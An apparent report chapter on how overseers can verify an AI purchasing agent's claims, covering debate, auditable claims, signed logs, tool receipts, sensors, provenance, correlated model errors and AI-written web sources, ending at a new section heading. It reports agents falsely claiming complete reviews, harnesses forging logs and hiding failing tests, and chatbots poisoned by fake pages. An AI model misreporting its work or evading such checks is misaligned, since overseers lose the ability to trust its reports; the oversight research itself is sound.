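The warehouse debate ended well because there was a photograph. Without one, the debaters can still agree that the answer depends on whether the loading bay was dry this morning, but the overseer can't see it. Alice still has to invent more details, perhaps that the night shift went home early and that a supervisor confirmed the flood by telephone, but she can do so safely if nobody can check those details either. If Alice would argue just as convincingly whether or not there had been a flood, the debate shouldn't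 change the overseer's estimate.

Questioning Alice more closely may not help. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) counts a passed check as evidence only if the check had a known chance of exposing a false claim. If an AI system says a conference schedule satisfies 50 requirements, and an organiser checks one at random against fixed records, the check has at least a 2% chance of exposing a faulty schedule. Asking Alice how deep the water was has no known chance of exposing a false claim, because a language model can give a plausible depth for a flood that never happened.

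The debate may still settle whether the purchasing agent had a basis for its claim, if Bob can show that the agent's logs contain no source for it, but it would not settle whether the flood happened.

A debater should also be able to win by arguing that the available evidence can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues recommend that judges reward such admissions of ignorance, but only if the debater successfully defends them. Otherwise models could learn to plead ignorance about everything. Bob could defeat an unjustified plea by producing the photograph.

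If there is no photograph, the overseer has at least learned from the debate to ask for a picture of the loading bay taken today. A picture from the supplier, the obvious source, may be unreliable because the supplier may have invented the flood, and anyone with an image generator can add water to a picture of a dry floor.

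## The case for records written by someone other than the agent

An overseer can arrange for evidence to be collected before the agent reports a flood. A company that buys parts from Harlow Fasteners every week knows that a delivery will eventually be late and that somebody may blame the warehouse. It can use the supply contract to require that an insurer install a water sensor on the warehouse floor and that the carrier's driver note the state of the loading bay at every collection. If the agent then reports a flood, the overseer can check two records that neither the agent nor the supplier wrote.

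Where such records exist and are accurate, they avoid most of the problems of the other methods. Checking a claim becomes almost as easy as looking up an order by its number, and it doesn't require a lucky search or a skilled judge. A more capable agent may argue better, but it can't change a log it has no access to. The parties also choose the evidence before anyone knows what it will show, so nobody can select only the page or photograph that supports their side.

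### How agents describe their own work

Agents' reports are unreliable even about their own actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs such as checking a billing service for security problems. All the files for a job fit in every model's working memory at once, so no model had to skip any. The researchers asked each agent in the prompt to explain how it had scoped its review, then used a program to search the transcript for the files it had read. The program was lenient, counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

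Even so, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could measure what the unread files cost the user.

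| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Left files unread and said so | 77% |

Agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their users at least knew that someone still had to read the remaining files.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Still, the agents had no need to guess, since their transcripts listed what they had opened. If the purchasing agent writes, "I have read all of Harlow's emails, and none of them contradicts the flood," an overseer can check in seconds whether it read them all by looking at the transcript, but has little reason to believe that it did without one.

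### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

A pile of logs settles nothing until people agree on what the logs would prove. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a rule that accountants already follow before they accept an audit. A claim about an agent is auditable if four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, including its version;
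- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for getting from the records to a verdict.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, but as Zhao notes, it doesn't specify which records settle a given claim.

Zhao's main example is a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Because that statement doesn't specify a policy, period or record, Zhao replaces it with an auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, called a grant, before the email goes out. The grant must name the recipient and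 contain the attachment's hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does.

The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. Zhao then works through five states of the evidence.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecided, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
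| The server logged a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged a delivery with the same recipient and hash at 10:02:15 | This email complied |
| The agent's chat window logged a confirmation, the gateway logged the delivery, and the server has no grant | This email broke the policy |
| The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage | Undecided |
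| The gateway logged four emails, but the agent's signed log contains only three | Undecided for the fourth, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

The email without a grant contradicts the claim about March if the server's log is complete. If the firm has lost that log, the grant may still have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. It is more useful to name the missing record, so that the firm knows what to preserve next time.

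The rewritten, auditable claim is weaker than the firm's original sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts one approval for a whole batch of documents. Even perfect records would not show whether the person who approved a grant understood what they were approving. Zhao invented the records for teaching and has not tested the method on a working agent.

A gateway can be useful even if nobody has written down a claim to test. If Anthropic had sent its test agents' form submissions through one, someone checking its log daily might have found the Philadelphia tip the next morning instead of ten weeks later.

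### Two histories with the same records

Zhao also proves when a verdict is impossible. Call a decision rule sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Now take two possible histories of the month, w₁ and w₂, which the paper calls worlds. The same-records lemma states that

if records(w₁) = records(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, a sound rule returns "undecided" in both.

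The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, which leaves "undecided".

Suppose that in one case the agent sent two emails in March, both with grants. In the other, it also sent a third without a grant and left it out of its log. The agent's log shows the same two entries in both cases, so an auditor who has only that log can't confirm that every email had a grant. With the gateway's log, the auditor can tell the two cases apart.

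By the lemma, one exception is enough to contradict a claim about every email, but supporting the claim requires full coverage. If the records establish that the agent sent an email and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the claim is false in every world that fits those records. However many compliant emails the auditor finds, the same records also fit a world where the agent sent one more email, without a grant, that nobody logged. To rule that world out, the auditor needs a record in which any violating email would have appeared.

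The claim "The warehouse flooded last night" asserts that something happened at least once, so one trustworthy observation of water supports it. To contradict it, the overseer needs records that show no water and would have shown it anywhere in the building at any time that night.

Requiring a rule that never makes a mistake is strict, since any sensor can fail. An overseer who accepts some risk of error can instead use the odds formula from the warehouse example. Even then, records don't help the overseer choose between two histories that would produce them with equal probability.

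Zhao's proofs assume that the agent may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and that the outside writers are accurate. Language models do invent actions. If the log may include invented actions, the auditor must consider more possible worlds, so claims become no easier to support, and the auditor can no longer use the agent's own entries to contradict a claim. The assumption that the outside writers are accurate is harder to drop.

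### Why a signed log can be incomplete

Companies often offer signed, tamper-evident logs as proof of what an agent did, but these logs can't show that the agent recorded every action. They usually use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. The chain stays intact if the agent never logs an action in the first place. The signature and chain check out equally well whether or not the agent sent a third, unlogged email, so by the lemma they can't support a claim that every email complied.

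In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness, the program that runs a model, carries out its tool calls and writes the log. They added a hash chain to the harness and made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 logs. Dai and colleagues also audited sixteen agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

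Logs can have gaps even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the message, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the message nor the rejection. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, 19 had messages missing for this or a similar reason.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered logs in one place, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

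Logs that the harness did not write worked much better. The researchers placed one logger, which the harness could not alter, between the harness and the model, and another where the harness started programs and changed files. Comparing these logs with the harness's own shows what the harness left out and what it added. On 84 new runs, with every rule fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. In a later test, a model that knew the rules tried to write fabrications that would pass. It succeeded only by reusing genuine sentences from the same log, and a one-line fix stopped that.

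In the hardest test, the harness misled the model as well, by changing the output of a failing software test to a pass before the model saw it. The log of messages to the model therefore also showed a pass. The other logger exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had recorded the exit code the test program returned. An overseer should therefore want a record made where the event happens, not only a record of what the agent is told.

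### Receipts for what a tool returned

Few overseers have time to compare two complete logs for each sentence an agent writes. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a quicker check of a claim's basis. When the model requests a tool, such as an email search, the surrounding software runs it and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few key facts and hashes of the input and output. The software signs the receipt with a secret key the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge one.

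The model must then label each claim with a basis and the matching receipt, if there is one. Basu took the six categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge.

| Basis | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "Harlow's email mentions a flood." | The receipt contains this fact |
| Inference | "Harlow seems worried about losing us." | The emails behind the inference exist |
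| Comparison | "This delay is like the one in March." | The comparison is valid |
| Cited source | "The local paper reports a flood." | The agent opened the paper's page |
| Absence | "Harlow hasn't written today." | The search returned nothing |
| None | "The water was a metre deep." | Nothing to check, so it flags the claim |

Stating whether a claim was observed or inferred tells an overseer more than marking it "verified" or "unverified". An agent that saw a storm warning and guessed that there was a flood would have to present the flood as an inference.

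Basu tested the method on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained planted errors.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

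The check raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses and took about 12 milliseconds. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers detected only 45% of the errors, with false alarms on 12%. Basu reports that receipts detected 91% of the errors overall, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%.

Planted errors are probably easier to detect than natural ones. A program made many of them by changing a number or a name in a correct answer, and receipts are best at exposing that kind of mismatch. A subtly misleading paraphrase might go undetected. The method also relies on the model to label its claims accurately. A model could label a guess as direct tool output, though it couldn't produce a receipt for a tool call that never happened.

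Like the agent's logs, receipts prove what the agent was shown, but not that it was true. A false email from Harlow's manager still gets a valid receipt, and it can mislead an AI judge as easily as it misled the agent. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims in the highest trust category were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned wrong data. The simulated tools seldom did that, but a real supplier might.

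The company that runs the agent also holds the signing key, so it could forge receipts. That hardly matters to an overseer inside the company, but the Philadelphia police would have had to trust Anthropic's receipts just as they had to trust its logs.

### Sensors

To learn about the flood itself, the overseer needs someone to record conditions in the warehouse. Zhao's four elements still apply if a definition of the event replaces the policy.

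| Element | Agreed in advance for Harlow's main warehouse |
|---|---|
| Definition | At least two centimetres of water on the storage floor |
| Period | From closing time to opening time the next morning |
| Records and writers | Floor sensors (the insurer), collection log and photograph of the loading bay (the carrier) |
| Decision rule | Supported if a sensor recorded water and the driver found the floor wet. Contradicted if every sensor reported a dry floor all night without a gap and the driver loaded as usual. Otherwise undecided. |

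The words "without a gap" matter because a flood can cut the power. A sensor that transmits only when it detects water sends nothing on a dry night or after a short circuit. If it instead reports every few minutes that the floor is dry, the overseer can tell a dry night from a failed sensor.

Checking a record cannot replace having an honest person write it. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) devised ten questions that the record of a decision should answer and four automatic checks for such records. He found that a false record passes all four checks. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records.

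Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, already use this approach. They have to settle claims about the world every day, so they name the evidence before taking bets. For example, Kalshi will settle some of its weather bets with data from The Weather Company (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets*).

When the evidence is named in advance, a cheat also knows what to tamper with. Polymarket, another such market, reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris with a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle Airport. On 6 April 2026 the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, according to Euronews (2026). One user, who had bet heavily on more than 21°C when most forecasts were around 18°C, made almost €30,000. On 15 April another spike turned a $119 bet into a $21,398 profit, according to Michigan Public's *French police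 probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Online commentators suspected that someone had heated the sensor with a hair dryer or a lighter. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint of tampering, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

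When these reports appeared, nobody had publicly established what happened. The best clue was an analytics firm's finding that no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike on 15 April. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at a different airport, which may be harder to reach but is still only one sensor. At Harlow's, somebody could empty a bucket over a floor sensor. Several sensors around the building would make that harder, particularly if the supplier doesn't know where they all are.

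### Signed photographs

A photograph of the loading bay would have settled the debate about the warehouse if the overseer could have been sure it was real. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and other companies back a technical standard to help with this, called C2PA after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera that follows the standard attaches signed information to each picture about which device took it, when and where.

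*Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a stronger version in which the camera's hardware protects the image from the sensor to the signature. The signature then shows that the picture came from an authenticated sensor. An image generator can't fake that unless someone extracts a key or subverts the camera, so a driver with such a camera could provide very good evidence.

Current products fall well short of this. Time and place matter most for the flood, and in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed both without detection. They replaced the timestamp on one signed image and altered the location on another, from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. They also describe how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature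 as valid. Genuine pictures can also fail verification. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later because its credentials had expired.

Engineers can fix these faults, and Golaszewski and colleagues explain how, but they can't make a signature guarantee that the attached information is true. As *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, a valid signature shows only which key signed the information and that nobody has changed it since. Somebody could use a genuine camera to photograph a floor they had hosed down, or a fake flood displayed on a good screen. Software looks for traces of the second trick, such as the wavy patterns that screens leave in photographs, but *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) notes that high-resolution screens leave fewer of these traces.

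An overseer can make some of these tricks harder by sending the driver a random word and asking for a picture of the bay with that word written on a card. A genuine photograph showing the right word must have been taken after the overseer sent it. A short video filmed while walking from the street to the bay would be harder to fake with a screen.

### Confirmation from a third party

An old way to get an outside record is to ask someone who knows. Auditors who want to verify a company's bank balance write to the bank. *AS 2310*, a standard from the American audit regulator (the PCAOB) for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires auditors to keep control of this process. The auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the requests and receives the replies, so the company can't answer on the bank's behalf.

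Some audit requests ask the recipient to reply only if the figures are wrong. The PCAOB does not accept these alone as sufficient evidence, because the auditor receives nothing whether the recipient agrees with the figures or throws the letter away. This reason fits the same-records lemma.

Wirecard, a German payments company, showed how confirmations can fail. It claimed to have $2.1 billion in the Philippines, and its auditor, EY, had seen account statements showing the money. Fortune (2020) reported that in June 2020 Wirecard admitted that EY could not confirm the money and had received "spurious balance confirmations", and that the two banks concerned denied that Wirecard was a client. According to the same article, many such frauds use forged papers, but in others someone bribes or coerces a bank employee into sending a false confirmation on the bank's real letterhead. An auditor who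 controls the correspondence is protected against most forgeries, but not against a bank employee who has been bribed or coerced.

An overseer checking on the flood should telephone the carrier, using the number in the company's own contract, not one from the supplier's email. If the purchasing agent makes the call and reports the answer, the overseer is relying on the agent's word again. It is also better to ask what the driver wrote down at this morning's collection than whether there was a flood. The driver made that note before anyone disputed the delivery, and the carrier probably needs it for its own invoices, so it is less likely to be false than an answer given today as a favour to a regular customer.

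## Are the sources and models that agree independent of one another?

The driver's note about the loading bay is good evidence because the driver saw the bay and hadn't heard from the supplier about a flood. An overseer who finds the same story on three web pages, or gets the same answer from five language models, seldom knows as much about why they agree. The value of their agreement depends on how often the pages or models make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this fairly well for models and much less well for web pages.

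### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

If the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.5, the five voters are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent voters, by the formula used earlier for estimates of the water's depth.

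That formula is for averages, so it is only a rough guide to votes, but a fuller calculation gives a similar answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) models correlated errors by giving each question a difficulty that all the voters share, so most of them will probably be wrong on a hard question. Under this model, five voters with a correlation of 0.5 reach only 61%.

| Voters | Majority right if errors are unrelated | If correlation is 0.25 | If correlation is 0.5 |
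|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% | 61% |
| 5 | 68% | 63% | 61% |
| 125 | 99% | 65% | 62% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 62%. On the other 38% of questions, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so extra votes make a wrong result more likely.

Correlation also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence. Five independent voters are all wrong 1% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are all wrong 17% of the time. An overseer who sees all five agree should then be 67% sure of the answer, compared with 88% if the voters were independent.

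### Different models, the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a collection called Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a collection from Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

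Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models also shared more than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies. In the most extreme case Kim and colleagues mention, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An overseer who picks the two best models from rival companies may therefore get a second opinion that is less independent than it seems.

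Some of this overlap may come from the questions. Many models may choose the same wrong option because it is plausible, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing a mistake. Faulty keys could also explain part of the link between overlap and accuracy, because better models make fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of their recorded errors comes from the key.

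The overlap also affects models that check other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the weaker models scored too high, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone.

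The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6%. So voting would help an overseer who doesn't know which model is best, but one who does know would do better to ask only that model.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is very weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' claim that the group collectively "knows" the answers. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

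Some of the hardest questions were about a document the models didn't have, or a court ruling too recent for their training data. The models failed together on these because they all lacked the same information, which choosing models from different companies can't fix.

### Five ways to count 125 votes

Majority voting may be the wrong way to combine answers. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways to combine them. The researchers asked five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, each question 25 times per model, for a total of 125 votes per question. They also had the models state their confidence and predict how other models would vote.

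| Rule | How it picks an answer |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The answer with the most votes |
| Highest confidence | The answer that came with the highest stated confidence |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Votes count in proportion to stated confidence |
| Prediction-weighted vote | Votes count in proportion to their predicted popularity |
| Surprisingly Popular | The answer with more votes than the models predicted |

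The 335 yes-or-no questions covered general facts, common sense, events after the models' training, and expert subjects. No rule consistently beat a single answer from a single model, and rules that helped on one set of questions often hurt on another.

On the questions about events after the models' training, every rule scored about 50%, no better than chance. Single answers scored the same, so the models apparently knew nothing useful about these events, and no way of counting their votes could fix that. The same limit applies to a flood last night, which also happened after the models' training.

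The models rarely included the informed minority that the Surprisingly Popular rule relies on. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, always choosing the opposite of the rule's answer would have been right 80% of the time. In the results for individual models, the rule scored between 8% and 29% on these questions, about the same as a majority vote. These results do not support the claim in an appendix to the paper that the rule brought large gains.

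Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, but the five models' single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that leading models of the time had failed. If different models made unrelated mistakes, the five tested here should still have got about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Their lower scores suggest that they share misconceptions with the models used to select the questions.

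The study used at most 100 questions per set, so the margin of error is often eight to ten percentage points either way, and a small benefit from voting could easily have gone unnoticed. On the common-sense questions, majority voting lowered the scores of three models by 23 or 24 points each. Such a large and uniform drop looks more like a fault in how the software read the answers than an effect of voting.

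Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested models on questions with no correct answer. They showed the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Some pairs of models agreed more than chance would produce, by up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale accounts for each model's preference for certain letters. Shared knowledge can't explain this agreement, so the models must have something else in common in how they respond to a prompt.

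Nobody knows how much these habits affect answers to meaningful questions. They matter most when a model has no information, because agents built on models from different companies might make the same guess, such as the same reason for a delay.

The models were better at predicting one another's votes than at finding the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using those predictions as a warning. If every model predicts that the others will name the weather as the cause, an overseer should look for evidence instead of counting the votes.

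### When a mixed panel helps

Asking a second model can still help. Liu measured how strongly errors were correlated in three kinds of panel and found that mixing models reduces the correlation. The last column applies the formula for the number of independent voters.

| Panel | Error correlation | What five votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One model asked repeatedly | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Several models from one family | 0.52 | 1.6 |
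| Models from different families | 0.47 | 1.7 |

These seemingly small differences had a large effect on hard mathematics. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, four models from different families that each answered once reached 70%. One of the four, Qwen3-235B, reached only 43% with a majority vote over 32 of its own answers. The other three may have been better at these problems, so Liu also compared panels of equal size whose members were equally accurate. The mixed panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher.

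A mixed panel works well on such problems because there are many ways to be wrong. If two models get the right answer and the other two make different mistakes, the right answer wins with only half the votes. Liu's formula for the worst outcome, in which the whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer, makes this clear:

P(all M agree on one wrong answer) = s^M × P(all M are wrong)

where M is the number of models and s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. In the example of five voters with a correlation of 0.5, all five are wrong 17% of the time. On a yes-or-no question s is 1, because there is only one wrong answer, so the overseer sees a unanimous mistake 17% of the time. If s were 0.5, this would fall to about 0.5%.

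Denisov-Blanch and colleagues considered yes-or-no questions the most favourable setting for voting, but by this formula they are the least favourable, so the study's results may understate how well voting works on other questions. An overseer should ask each model "What happened at Harlow's warehouse last night?" rather than "Did it flood?". Wrong answers to an open question can still match, though. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got an open-ended mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

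The risk of a unanimous mistake varies by subject. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Liu's four models all gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of the problems, and when all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time. The corresponding figures were 3% and 77% for graduate-level science questions, and 14% and 70% for a broad test of knowledge. On some of the science questions, every model followed the same textbook convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual unit when the question required another.

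*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) tested many combinations of 15 older open models on 11 sets of questions. It compared each team with its best member, using the same total number of answers for both. Among 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, 92% were more accurate than their best member. The average gain was only 1.3% over the best member and 3.7% over the middle-ranking member. The 586 teams share the same few models, so their results are far from being 586 independent confirmations.

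These results conflict less with the Colombian one than they seem to. A mixed panel usually beats its average member, and it beats asking one model repeatedly. It may slightly beat its best member if its members are about equally good, but weak members can outvote a much stronger one, as probably happened in the Colombian test. Till and colleagues warn that models that share a mistake can also outvote the only one that knows an obscure subject.

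For a claim like the flood, varying the evidence probably matters more than varying the models. If one model reads the carrier's log and another reads the river gauge, their answers have separate grounds even if the models are copies of each other. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues similarly note that changes that produce real independence usually bring in new information.

### Web pages written by models

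The case for searching the web rested on the assumption that most people who write about a flood have never heard of the agent. That may still be true, but a growing number of pages have no human author. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified 3,056 of them, about 16%, as AI-written.

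| Search engine | Cited pages classified as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share may well be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent models, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-run. Some of those articles may have had human authors, so the real miss rate is uncertain.

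Of the AI-written pages, 97% came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. Most sites the engines cited appeared only once or twice, so a reader is unlikely to know their reputation. One of the more common sources of AI-written pages was a site that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". An agent that cites it is relying on another AI system's search of the web.

Allaham and Diakopoulos stress that AI-written text isn't necessarily poor, and they didn't test whether the pages were false or copied from one another, so the 16% doesn't measure dependence. The figure matters here because a model that writes about a flood hasn't been to the warehouse. Everything true in its article came from somewhere else, perhaps a page that the overseer has already counted. Comparing the wording won't reveal the shared source if the model has reworded it.

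### A disease and a championship

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two fake research papers on a preprint server, where papers appear without peer review. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that the whole thing was made up.

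By April, Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, and others followed questions that only described the symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström adds that the chatbots suggested allergies and conjunctivitis before bixonimania.

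Then three researchers in India cited the fake papers in an article for Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström says the article made the chatbots treat the disease as more real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal retracted the article after the hoax came to light.

Someone checking on bixonimania at that point could have found eight sources that treated the disease as real: two blog posts, two preprints, a journal article and three chatbots. All eight traced back to one research team, so they were not independent. The journal article was the most misleading, because readers assume that peer reviewers have checked an article's claims, and here the reviewers had let the fake papers through.

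The BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a single page on his own website that called him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within a day, Gemini, ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

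Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so Germain's page had no competition. The condition of Harlow's warehouse is just as obscure. If the supplier posts a flood notice on its website tonight, several AI assistants may repeat it tomorrow, and an overseer who asks all of them will get several answers that all come from the supplier's notice.

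Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to replace Germain's claim by publishing a page that named her as the winner of a newer contest, but the AI system she targeted kept naming Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guesses that his claim had grown stronger because other pages had mentioned it by then, including his own BBC article explaining that the championship was fake. He hasn't tested this, but if he is right, a published denial can count as a further source for the claim it denies.

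### Breaking a false consensus

A group that agrees on something false may correct itself if somebody checks the facts, but one check is rarely enough. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) calculates how many checks it takes in a simple model. For example, 16 agents might each keep a note of whether a shipment has left, with 14 of the notes wrong. At each step, a randomly chosen agent replaces its note with the majority view of three notes picked at random. The error tends to spread if more than half the notes are wrong and to die out if fewer than half are.

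A check replaces one randomly chosen note with the correct value from an authoritative record. Some checks are wasted on notes that are already right, so the number needed to bring the average share of wrong notes down from 14/16 to one half is

16 × ln(0.875 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 9

After nine random checks, however, the group ends up agreeing on the truth only 52% of the time, because the outcome depends on chance. It needs 23 checks for a 95% probability of success, more than the number of notes, because random checks often repeat a note. Checking each of the 16 notes once would correct them all.

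Gupta then replaced the majority rule with two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, and tested whether the timing of checks matters. Gupta ran each combination of model and timing 18 times, with 12 checks among the 128 steps of each run. When two of three reports were wrong, GPT-4.1 mini adopted the wrong value in 95 of 96 cases, so it behaved almost exactly like the majority rule. GPT-4.1 nano was more erratic.

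| Wrong notes at the end | Checks at the start | Checks spread out | Checks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34% | 60% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51% | 42% | 31% |

Early checks had the best average for mini, as the majority-rule calculation had predicted, but the worst for nano. With so few runs, chance could account for every difference Gupta had planned to test, so the experiment doesn't establish when to check.

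Late checks also look better in the table than they are, because the count came right after them, before the remaining wrong notes could spread again. None of mini's 18 runs with late checks ended with every note correct. With early checks, 11 runs ended with every note correct, but another six ended with every note wrong.

All of this assumes that an authoritative record exists and that the agents can't copy it. Gupta acknowledges that if they can copy it, it is better to read the record once and correct every note at the same time. The warehouse has no such record, and the closest substitute may be a call to the carrier. An overseer who learns from the driver that the loading bay was dry should tell every agent and correct every file that mentions the flood. If the overseer corrects only one file, the next agent that compares three of them will probably add the flood back to it.

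## How well do judges decide when they cannot look up the answer?

Once an overseer has collected evidence about Harlow's warehouse, a person or a model must still decide what it shows. The judge may have to decide whether the driver's note outweighs the supplier's email, whether a web page is about the right flood, or which of two debaters is telling the truth. Researchers test such judgements with questions whose answers they know but hide from the judge. In their experiments, judges have been right between about half the time and about nine times in ten.

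### Debates about a hidden story

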